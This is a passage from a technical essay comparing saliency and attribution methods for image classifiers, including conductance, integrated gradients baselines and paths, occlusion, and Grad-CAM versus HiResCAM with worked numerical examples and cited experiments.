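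Conductance, the measure that Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, treats these two networks alike. It multiplies the derivative at each point by the rate at which the activation is changing there, where Integrated Grad-CAM uses the total change so far. For a hidden unit with activation $y$, a network function $F$ and a line from the baseline $x'$ to the image $x$,

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

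The second equality follows from the chain rule. In both $f$ and $g$, the activation of the unit that receives $x_1$ rises at a rate of 3 on the second half of the line, so its conductance is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The conductances of all units in a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that conductance is equivalent to a path version of integrated gradients applied to the hidden neurons, which explains this completeness.

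If a network replaces an activation $y$ with $T(y)$ and later undoes the change, the derivative of $F$ with respect to the activation is divided by $T'(y)$ and the activation's rate of change is multiplied by it. These factors cancel, so conductance stays the same for any smooth reversible $T$, including squaring a positive activation. Conductance still differs between the two networks that add three numbers, because their mechanisms differ. With a baseline of zeros and the input (5, 1, 0), the adding unit has a conductance of 6 in the first network and 1 in the second.

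Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with simpler scores in two experiments on GoogLeNet. In the first, they correlated each score with the fall in the class score when a filter was removed. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.07 for activation alone, and 0.92 for gradient times activation, the product that HiResCAM uses. They argue that this test favours gradient times activation because removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient. In the second, they used each score to select filters and trained small classifiers on them to distinguish five classes. With five filters, average accuracy over four tasks was 68.85% for conductance and 56.94% for gradient times activation. With twenty filters, the gap narrowed to 87.79% against 84.39%. These results support using conductance to choose filters, but they do not test it as a heat map.

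Adding up the conductances of all channels at each grid position gives a map. The map stays the same under any smooth reversible change that acts on the channels at each position separately. The table compares this map with the other remedies; "yes" means the map stays the same.

| Change to the network | Grad-CAM after removing normalisation layers | Grad-CAM with a reference | Integrated Grad-CAM | Conductance by position |
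|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a normalisation layer | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adding another constant and removing it later | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Mixing channels and unmixing them later | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Squaring a positive channel and taking the root later | no | no | no | yes |
| Subtracting 1 before a ReLU instead of after it, as in $f$ and $g$ | no | no | no | yes |
| Flipping the grid before pooling | no | no | no | no |

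Dhamdhere and colleagues also have a way to avoid the flipped grid. For a single filter, they leave out the formula's sum over inputs, which gives each pixel a value for the credit that reaches it through that filter. Flipping the filter's grid only reorders the units in the sum, so the pixel map stays the same. Mixing the channels changes the map because it replaces the filters. Adding up the pixel maps of every filter in a layer removes this dependence, but the total is integrated gradients, which contains no information about the layer.

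## The case that input-based methods depend on other choices

Integrated gradients and occlusion give functionally equivalent networks the same map, but only after the user has made several choices that neither the network nor the image determines. Sarpong and Commey's central claim in their survey is that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They list five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow from one to the other, which altered inputs to try, and which rule to use for passing credit back through the layers. The last matters for methods like DeepLIFT and LRP, while the other four shape the maps of input-based methods. If Grad-CAM is defective because its maps depend on more than a network's behaviour, input-based methods may have the same defect.

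These choices can change a map considerably. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think much of the reported disagreement arises because the methods compute different quantities.

### Baselines

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the role of the baseline with the function $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. From the baseline (0, 0), the straight line consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The derivative with respect to each input equals the value of the other, so integrated gradients gives each input

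$$\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

From the baseline (1, 0), only $x_2$ changes, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 1 along the whole line, so the attributions are (0, 1). The function, the input and the total credit are the same in both cases. Sarpong and Commey regard both attributions as valid because they answer different questions. One compares the input with a state where both features are absent, and the other with a state where $x_1$ is present.

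Integrated gradients gives zero credit to every pixel that matches the baseline, so the choice of baseline determines which pixels can receive credit. With a black baseline, the black pupil of an eye receives none, even if the classifier depends on the pupil to recognise a face.

The score $f = x_2 - x_1$ is high when the second pixel is bright and the first is dark. At (0, 1) the score is 1. A black baseline of (0, 0) gives the attributions (0, 1), so all the credit goes to the bright pixel. A white baseline of (1, 1) gives (1, 0), and a grey one of (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.5, 0.5). The score is 0 at all three baselines, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one.

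Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, measured the effect of the baseline on trained classifiers. They tested how well the maps separated regions that human annotators had marked from the rest of the image. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results for ordinary integrated gradients were:

| Images | Black baseline | Average of black and white | Average of two random baselines |
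|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (Inception) | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| Open Images (ResNet) | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |

Random baselines did best on everyday photographs and worst on the retinal ones, although the retinal sample had only 165 images. Even if one baseline had clearly done best overall, that would not have shown it was correct, because a map can match the annotations without showing what the network used. Averaging over several baselines makes the result depend less on any one of them, but the user still has to choose the set.

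### Paths

With the baseline fixed, the total credit is fixed too, but its division among the inputs depends on the path. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ again, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and let $x_1 = \alpha$ and $x_2 = \alpha^2$. The attributions are

$$\int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3} \quad\text{and}\quad \int_0^1 \alpha \cdot 2\alpha\, d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The straight line gives 1/2 each, and changing one input at a time gives everything to the input that changes last.

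Choosing the straight line still leaves some choice, because whether a line is straight depends on how the inputs are stored. If a program stores the square root of $x_2$ instead of $x_2$, a straight line in the stored values is the curve above, so integrated gradients gives 1/3 and 2/3. The affine scale invariance of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn covers changes such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, but not changes such as taking a square root.

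The dependence is easy to see on a path that returns to its starting point. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1), and straight back to (0, 0) gives total attributions of (−1/2, 1/2), although the input ends where it began. Kapishnikov and colleagues tested 50 random loops on each of 200 ImageNet photographs. They treat zero as the correct attribution for every pixel, because the attributions of a loop and its reverse cancel. The mean squared error of integrated gradients was 3.6 to 5.2 times that of their own method, depending on the network.

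Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the straight-line path collects noise from large gradients on irrelevant pixels. Their method, guided integrated gradients (Guided IG), therefore moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step, typically a tenth of those that have not yet reached their final values. For example, suppose $f = 2x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ and the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The derivatives are $2 + x_2$ and $1 + x_1$, which are 2 and 1 at the start, so $x_2$ moves first and receives an attribution of 1. Then $x_1$ moves with a derivative of 3 and receives 3. Guided IG gives (3, 1), while the straight line gives (2.5, 1.5).

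Guided IG takes the same path for equivalent networks, as an earlier section explained. Kapishnikov and colleagues claim that it is implementation invariant without conditions, which is correct in exact arithmetic. Sarpong and Commey, however, mark it as only conditionally invariant. They also describe the path as following the steepest derivative, which is the reverse of the published rule and would give (2, 2) in the example.

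Rounding is a better reason for the conditional mark. For $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, both derivatives are 1 at (0, 0). If a rounding error makes the derivative for $x_1$ slightly smaller, Guided IG moves $x_1$ first and the attributions are (1, 2). If it makes the derivative for $x_2$ smaller, they are (2, 1). Integrated gradients gives (1.5, 1.5) in both cases, apart from the rounding error. Folding a normalisation layer introduces errors of this kind, so it could in principle change Guided IG's path. In an image with thousands of pixels, changing the order of a few with nearly equal gradients should usually matter much less.

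Guided IG also has a setting that forces its path to cross the straight line at a chosen number of points. On the retinal photographs, with a black baseline, using 40 points instead of none raised agreement with the annotators from 0.619 to 0.865. On ImageNet, the same change lowered agreement from 0.712 to 0.690. So the path made a larger difference on the retinal photographs than the baseline did in the table above.

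Other paths depend on an assumption about the world. Michiels and colleagues write that earlier researchers chose paths for numerical reasons, such as reducing noise, whereas their own path follows a causal graph of the inputs. Someone who knows the network completely can therefore still dispute the attributions by disputing the graph.

### Ways of removing pixels

Occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP do not need a path, but they must replace the pixels they remove with something. For the score $f = x_2 - x_1$ at (0, 1), covering $x_1$ with black lowers the score by 0, and covering $x_2$ with black lowers it by 1. With white, the drops are 1 and 0.

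The size of the patch matters as well. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog from either its face or its tail, with the score $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 when the face and tail are visible and 0 when they are covered. If both are visible, a patch that covers only one leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both features zero. A patch large enough to cover both lowers the score by 1. Shapley values average over the two orders of removal and give each feature 1/2.

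Users can also blur the removed region, copy pixels from other images, or have a generative model fill the gap with something plausible. Sarpong and Commey point out that a generative model adds its own assumptions, which then need checking. A plain black or grey patch avoids the extra model but produces an image unlike any in the training data. The score may then fall because the patch is unfamiliar rather than because the hidden pixels were important.

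### Networks that agree only on real images

Implementation invariance covers only networks that agree on every input. A user who only classifies photographs, however, might call two networks equivalent if they agree on all photographs. Under this looser definition, input-based methods can also produce different maps for equivalent networks.

Suppose that two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal in every real image. The models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ then agree on all real images. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1, 0) for $f$ and (0, 1) for $g$. Occlusion with black gives the same attributions, because covering the first pixel produces (0, 1), where $f$ falls to 0 and $g$ stays at 1.

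Occlusion tests the models on images that never occur, but the problem also arises without such tests. Integrated gradients evaluates only the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the two pixels are equal, as they are in real images. Its answers still differ between the models because the derivative with respect to $x_1$ depends on values at neighbouring points where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are unequal. Sarpong and Commey describe a path that stays inside the region of real data as one that queries the model only where it was trained. This is true of the model's values, but if the region is as thin as a line, the gradients also depend on values just outside it.

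A version of the Shapley value can remove the disagreement by using the average output over real images that match the known features, instead of replacing missing features with a baseline. Suppose half of the real images are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). With no features known, the average output of $f$ is 1/2. Learning either pixel raises it to 1, because each pixel reveals the other, and learning the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each pixel's contribution is 1/4. The calculation for $g$ is identical.

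However, $x_2$ then receives credit in $f$, which does not depend on it. This violates the dummy axiom, which requires zero credit for $x_2$ in $f$. Completeness then requires the full credit of 1 for $x_1$. For $g$, the two axioms require 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. A method with a real image as its baseline therefore cannot satisfy both axioms and also give identical maps to all networks that agree on real images. Researchers disagree about which property to keep. Sarpong and Commey cite one group that recommends replacing features independently of each other in almost all cases, and another that prefers averages over matching data for risk management.

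This dependence is less troubling than the one in Grad-CAM because it reflects a real difference in behaviour. The outputs of $f$ and $g$ differ on the image (0, 1), which could matter if a new camera produced images with unequal pixels. In Grad-CAM, the map can change when a network adds a constant to a hidden channel and later subtracts it, even though this doesn't change the output for any image. Dependence on the choice of inputs can also mislead, however. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates unfairly on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations hide the discrimination.

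### Class scores and probabilities

The result of an input-based method can depend on which output it explains. Two networks can give the same softmax probabilities for every input array but have different class scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that this amount can be any function of the image, so the gradient of a class score can be changed almost at will. They conclude that a single score's gradient may contain no information about how the network tells classes apart.

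The added term can even change which input appears most important. With two classes whose scores are $2x_1$ and 0, adding $5x_2$ to both changes the gradient of the first score from (2, 0) to (2, 5). The logarithm of a probability does not have this problem. Writing $z_i$ for the score of class $i$ and $p_i$ for its probability,

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_i p_i \nabla z_i.$$

Adding a function $t$ to every score adds $\nabla t$ to the first term and subtracts $\sum_i p_i \nabla t$. The probabilities sum to 1, so the two changes cancel.

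Layer-based methods have the same weakness. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG19, a 19-layer version of VGG, by adding to every class score ten times the sum of the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM maps computed from the class score moved to the top left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while maps computed from the probability did not change. Lerma and Lucas tested only a few images, as a proof of concept, but adding the same amount to every class score never changes softmax probabilities. They also show that further training would not remove the added term, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

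Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that score gradients in ordinary networks look sensible because a class score also measures how typical an image is of its class, as a statistical model of the images would. To test this, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that pushed its scores towards such a measure. The gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations, but accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20% at the setting they used for the comparison. If they are right, a score gradient partly reflects what images of the class look like, not only what distinguishes them from other classes.

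Explaining probabilities removes the ambiguity but changes what is explained. A patch of fur that raises the scores for every animal equally receives no credit for the choice of "dog" over "cat", even if it is the main reason the "dog" score is high. Users of both kinds of method therefore have to choose which output to explain, so this choice does not favour Grad-CAM over input-based methods.

### Kinks in automatic differentiation

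As an earlier section showed, software that sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0 returns the wrong gradient at $x = 0$ for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$. A different convention would not solve the problem. If the software sets the slope at zero to $s$, the chain rule gives $2s$ for this expression, which is correct only when $s$ is 1/2. But applying a ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so

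$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(-x))$$

also equals $x$. For this version the chain rule gives $2s^2$, which is 1/2 when $s$ is 1/2. No single value of $s$ makes both gradients correct.

In integrated gradients, one such point normally has a small effect. With a baseline of −1, an input of 1 and 20 evenly spaced points that include zero, the first expression gives 2 × 19/20 = 1.9 instead of 2. Using more points reduces the error. Exact zeros arise more often in networks without biases. A black image stored as zeros puts every ReLU in such a network at its kink, so the software's gradient at the black baseline may be wrong. Leaving the baseline out of the sum avoids this.

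The error is larger when the whole line lies on a kink, as in the earlier example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, where two ways of computing the maximum gave opposite attributions. Replacing the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation whose slope at zero is 1/2, gives (1/2, 1/2) for both versions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated gradients for networks with ReLU and max functions agrees with integrated gradients for their softplus approximations, so smoothing is consistent with the method where it is already defined.

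### Shifting the input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues tested a different kind of invariance. They compared two networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. One received pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other received the same images with values from −1 to 0. The networks had the same weights, and a change to the first-layer biases cancelled the shift, so they made the same predictions.

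A single pixel is enough to show the effect. Let the first network compute $2x$ and the second $2x + 2$.

| | Values from 0 to 1 | Values from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value of the pixel | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Score | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1.5 | 1.5 |

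A baseline of zero is a black image in the first encoding but a white one in the second. On the digits, Kindermans and colleagues found that gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and a form of LRP each gave different maps for the two networks. The plain gradient gave identical maps, as did integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline in both encodings.

The input-shift test differs from implementation invariance because its two networks are not functionally equivalent. They return different scores for the same array of numbers and agree only when each receives the image in its own encoding. A method can therefore fail the test without violating the axiom. If the scores match for every image after the shift, the derivatives match too, whatever the weights, so the plain gradient passes. Kindermans and colleagues state that it would fail if the two networks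 had different weights, even if all their predictions matched. Their statement does hold for methods such as guided backpropagation, which use special rules.

The same issue arises whenever engineers move image normalisation into a model. Most classifiers expect pixel values that have had a mean subtracted and then been divided by a scale. A program can do this before calling the model, or the model can do it in its first layer. Suppose the mean is 0.5, the scale is 0.25, and the rest of the network doubles the result. A pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.4 and produces a score of 0.8 in both arrangements. With the normalisation outside the model, the gradient is 2, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives 0.8, because zero stands for mid-grey. With the normalisation inside, the gradient is 8, and the zero baseline, which is now black, gives 4.8.

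Moving the normalisation changes even the plain gradient here, because the normalisation rescales the input as well as shifting it. If the red and blue channels have different scales, their relative importance in a gradient map changes too. Integrated gradients gives 4.8 in both arrangements if the baseline is a black photograph, converted like any other image. Grad-CAM needs no baseline, and its map stays the same because the hidden layers receive the same numbers as before.

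This example is the best support for the third view. As an earlier section showed, Grad-CAM's map depends on where one cuts the network in two, and an input-based map likewise depends on where one cuts the whole program that turns a photograph into a score. Engineers sometimes move that cut too.

### Holding the choices fixed

Defenders of input-based methods can reply that these choices can be inspected. Sarpong and Commey themselves say that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline or if they present the result as the only correct one. In their reporting checklist, they ask authors to name the model, the exact output and the baseline, among other things. They add that researchers can learn about the model from a disagreement between two methods only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

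A baseline image also works for any classifier that accepts images, whatever its layers. A hospital comparing two suppliers' networks can use the same black photograph, straight path and type of output for both. Any difference between the maps then comes from the functions, apart from the effects of kinks and rounding. The hospital cannot make the same comparison with Grad-CAM, because even if it specifies the last convolutional layer of each network, those layers may represent an image in unrelated ways, and they can differ even between functionally equivalent networks. The reply works best if the hospital describes the baseline as a photograph rather than an array of zeros, since the same array can stand for different images, as the normalisation example shows.

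Some classifiers do share hidden layers that a team can hold fixed, because teams often build several classifiers by retraining only the last layers of one network. And even a shared baseline may not be equally neutral for every network. If two networks give a photograph a score of 5, but the first gives a black image 0 and the second gives it 4, integrated gradients has a total of 5 to divide for the first network and 1 for the second. The difference comes from the functions, as the axiom requires, but a black image represents the absence of evidence much better for the first network than for the second.

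The reply also does not show that the fixed choice is good. Using a black baseline for every network makes the maps comparable, but none of them can assign attribution to a black pupil. The plain gradient needs no baseline, path or replacement pixels, so the survey's claim applies least to it. The gradient still depends on the output and on the units of the input, and it can be zero for a pixel that the prediction depends on.

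The strength of the reply depends on the user's goal. When a user explains a single network that will never change, the layer in Grad-CAM and the baseline in integrated gradients are both settings that the user can report and others can reproduce. An input-based method has an advantage when the user compares networks, or rewrites one and wants the explanation to stay the same, because its settings do not refer to anything inside the network.

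## Whether layer-based maps mark regions the network does not use

If no change to a region of an image can change a network's score, a map of contributions should leave that region blank. The dummy axiom requires this. The input gradient satisfies the axiom, as do integrated gradients for any baseline or path. Grad-CAM can violate it, and one network is enough to show this, without an equivalent network for comparison.

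### How averaging misplaces credit

Grad-CAM can mark regions the network does not use because it averages a channel's derivatives over all positions. Suppose a channel has activations of 2 and 2 at two positions, and the score equals the first activation. The derivatives are 1 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.5 and multiplies both activations by this weight, which gives (1, 1). The two positions look equally important, although the score does not depend on the second. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative and gives (2, 0).

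Averaging can also hide positions that matter. If the score is the first activation minus the second, the derivatives are 1 and −1. Their average is 0, so the Grad-CAM map is blank for every image. With activations of 3 and 1, the score is 2, and HiResCAM gives (3, −1), which also sums to 2.

Grad-CAM can also give a position the wrong sign. If the score is 3a₁ − a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the activations at two positions, the derivatives are 3 and −1, and their average is 1. When both activations are 2, Grad-CAM gives (2, 2), which marks the second position as evidence for the class even though it lowers the score by 2. HiResCAM gives (6, −2).

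*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) describes this problem and proposes HiResCAM as the solution. Draelos and Carin point out that each channel's contribution to a Grad-CAM map has the same pattern as its feature map, or the reverse if the weight is negative. Grad-CAM therefore cannot show that a network uses the same channel differently in different places.

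### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin prove their main result for networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer. The class score is then

$$s = \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k(i,j)\,A_k(i,j) + b,$$

with a separate weight for every channel and position. The derivative of the score with respect to $A_k(i,j)$ is $w_k(i,j)$, so HiResCAM's value at a position is exactly what that position adds to the score. The values add up to the score minus the bias. Grad-CAM replaces the weights with their average over the channel, which breaks this accounting.

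In networks that average each feature map before a single linear layer, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer, because the derivatives there are the same at every position. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet among these networks. In these networks, Grad-CAM's averaging can cause errors only at earlier layers, where the derivatives usually differ between positions. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) compared the two methods on ImageNet photographs and found practically identical scores for overlap with the object and for the effect of removing pixels.

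Draelos and Carin's guarantee does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, but part of it still holds for them. If the later layers ignore a position completely, the derivative there is zero for every image, and so is HiResCAM's value. But a zero no longer shows that the position was unimportant, because the derivative is also zero where the score has levelled off. Integrated gradients was designed to solve this problem.

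### Comparisons of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, so that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM could produce different maps. They trained the networks to recognise 20 kinds of object in the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs and measured the distance between each map and the locations the network had used. For Grad-CAM, the mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, depending on the class and the network. For HiResCAM it was always 0, because they computed the "locations used" by multiplying weights and activations, which is HiResCAM's own formula for these networks. The experiment therefore measures how far Grad-CAM departs from HiResCAM and does not test HiResCAM independently.

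Grad-CAM did better than HiResCAM when compared with human outlines and when judged by people. Draelos and Carin measured how well each map overlapped with a human outline of the object, dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered together. The average was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet variant, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet variant. They also showed online workers 250 pairs of maps and collected 3,750 judgements. For most classes, the workers more often described the Grad-CAM map as bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of judgements and HiResCAM in 13%.

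Draelos and Carin reject overlap with the object as a measure of correctness. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map marks only the tracks and gets a low overlap score. On this view, their crowd study is a warning that people may prefer a map that covers the whole object even if the network used only part of it. For two lung findings in chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network for the wrong reason. These were selected examples, so they do not show how often such errors occur.

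Recent tests suggest that Grad-CAM's averaging matters in networks that do not pool. Face-recognition networks typically flatten the last feature maps into a list, which keeps a separate weight for each position. Zhang and Günther tested such networks by removing pixels in the order a map ranked them and measuring how quickly the networks lost the ability to match faces. On pairs of frontal and profile photographs, their largest network scored 74.91 with Grad-CAM and 59.26 with a version that does not average, where lower is better. When they instead added pixels to an empty image, it scored 85.21 with Grad-CAM and 94.36 with the other version, where higher is better.

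Medical results are more mixed. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), a study of a network that detects prostate cancer, reports that HiResCAM maps agreed well with occlusion maps, which do not depend on any hidden layer. But it also reports that CAM and Grad-CAM++ did better than HiResCAM in a removal test once larger shares of the input were gone.

### A theorem about networks with random weights

Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied the averaging error in networks that cannot use part of the image. Their theorem concerns a simple network that applies $V$ filters to a greyscale image, followed by a ReLU, max-pooling and one linear layer. They zero all the weights that connect the lower half of the pooled feature maps to the score, so the lower half of the image has no effect on the score, apart from a few pixels near the boundary. The filters and remaining weights are drawn independently from a normal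 distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$, as they might be before training.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the expected Grad-CAM value at each position. If $V$ is greater than 20,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(i,j)] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2.$$

Here $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after pooling, and $m$ is the patch of the image under the filter at position $(i,j)$. The length $\lVert m\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The bound is therefore positive wherever the patch is not completely black, in the lower half as well as the upper half.

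The proof has three main steps.

1. Grad-CAM's weight for a channel is an average of the linear layer's weights, which are random with mean zero. The channel weight is therefore also normally distributed around zero.
2. Once the filters are fixed, the weighted sum of the feature maps at any position is normal with mean zero. Its standard deviation $\sigma$ depends on the activations at that position, but not on whether the linear layer uses them.
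3. Grad-CAM's ReLU removes the negative values. The average of what remains is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is positive unless all the activations are zero.

Without the ReLU, the expected value would be zero everywhere. The theorem shows that, before training, equally bright patches have the same expected value whether or not the network uses them. It does not show that Grad-CAM always marks unused regions, because in any one random network, an unused position with some activity is as likely to get a negative weighted sum, which the ReLU sets to zero, as a positive one.

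The theorem requires more than 20 filters only because of an inequality used to simplify the result. The exact expected value is positive for any number of filters. The other conditions matter more. The theorem applies to a network's initial weights, which training changes, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research in which some networks stay close to their initial weights. The theorem also assumes a single linear layer, which they note has been the dominant design since ResNet. But ResNet averages each feature map before its linear layer, so that layer cannot ignore half of a channel's positions.

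### A trained network with a dead zone

To test a realistic network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16 and trained it on ImageNet. They removed the last pooling layer, which left 256 feature maps of 14 by 14 positions before the first fully connected layer. They fixed that layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of each map at zero, so the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not affect the output. They call this area the dead zone. The network's top choice was correct for 66.5% of validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeros.

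They built two test sets of 100 images each, with one image per kind of animal. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another of the same kind of animal. The joins are visible, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to produce pictures of one animal on top of another, then cropped them so that the lower animal lay mostly in the dead zone.

The metric compares the dead zone with the whole map $\Lambda$:

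$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{dead zone}}\rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda\rVert_2}.$$

A correct map scores 0. The metric squares the map's values, adds them up and takes a square root, so it is not a percentage of the map's brightness. A map with the same value everywhere would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or 49 when multiplied by 100. The table gives average scores, also multiplied by 100.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
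|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that give the highest class score when the map is used as a mask on the image. It has the same fault as the others because, like every method in the table except HiResCAM, it uses one weight for a whole channel. If a channel responds to fur and the fur in the upper part of the image raises the score, the channel gets a positive weight, and the map also highlights any fur in the dead zone. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM have this fault too, even though they replace gradients with tests on the model's output. Eigen-CAM does worse than a uniform map, which is possible because it ignores the class score.

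Most of these methods still mark the dead zone less than a uniform map would. Results varied between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2025) repeats the theorem and these scores unchanged. The only limitation of the theorem it names is the focus on initialisation.

A Grad-CAM map that highlights the second animal, in the dead zone, is useful for finding every animal in the picture, because the convolutional layers did detect that animal. But the map does not explain the score, because the second animal contributed nothing to it. The mechanistic view does not justify using the map to explain the score either, since the network's later layers discard those activations.

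HiResCAM's score of 0 also needs careful interpretation, because a completely blank map would have no marks in the dead zone either. HiResCAM's derivatives are zero in the bottom nine rows of the grid, so the enlarged map is blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image. Only rows 171 to 224 lie in the dead zone. The metric does not penalise the map for always leaving rows 89 to 170 blank, although they make up 37% of the image and can affect the network's score.

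The study did not include input-based methods, but the input gradient and integrated gradients would score 0, even though neither is designed to leave those 82 rows blank. Occlusion also gives zero for any patch wholly within the dead zone, but a patch that crosses the boundary can give credit to pixels inside the zone. RISE, however, gives an unused pixel roughly the average score of all the masked copies, which is usually not zero.

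### What enlarging the map assumes

HiResCAM leaves these rows blank because, like Grad-CAM, it ends by enlarging a small grid to the size of the image. On a 224 by 224 image, each cell of a 14 by 14 grid covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The cell's activation can depend on a much larger area, its receptive field, but drawing the cell's value over the block suggests that the activation describes those pixels.

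In VGG-16, each 3 by 3 convolution extends the receptive field by one position on each side, and each pooling layer doubles the pixel distance between neighbouring positions. At the last convolutional layer, the receptive field is 196 by 196 pixels. A map cell drawn over 256 pixels can therefore depend on up to 38,416 pixels.

This explains the 82 missing rows. In the masked network, only the top five rows of the grid affect the score, and they cover the top 80 pixel rows. The fifth row is centred at about pixel row 72, and its receptive field extends another 98 rows down, to row 170. The dead zone starts just below that. HiResCAM correctly identifies the five rows of hidden positions that the network uses, but the enlarged map does not show all the pixels that influenced them.

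Draelos and Carin consider enlarging the map acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) is more sceptical because nothing guarantees that hidden positions correspond simply to pixels. It notes that networks trained to label every pixel have a reason to keep information in place, since each position must describe its own surroundings. Training a classifier with only one label per image does not require this.

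The size of the receptive field overstates the problem, because it includes every pixel that could have any effect, and pixels near the centre usually have more influence. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) describes the typical influence as a bell-shaped bump and proposes drawing each cell that way instead of interpolating between cells. The map then better reflects the area that influences each cell, but the method assumes that the influence is centred on the cell.

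Zhang and Günther tested whether each position in the last feature maps depends on the image area beneath it. For each position, they altered the image in small steps to push the activations there towards zero, then recorded which pixels had changed most. In a photograph of a bear, some positions in ResNet-101 depended mainly on a small area, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on the body and the background. In a face-recognition network with 34 layers, the positions mostly depended on the areas beneath them. In networks with 50 and 101 layers, the areas grew and shifted, so that positions at the top of the grid depended on the centre of the face.

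Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarged maps are unreliable for deep networks. However, their evidence for the shift is a few example images, and their procedure finds one way to suppress the activation at a position, which may not involve all the pixels that normally activate it. Their results show that misalignment occurs, but not how common or large it is.

### How information moves between positions

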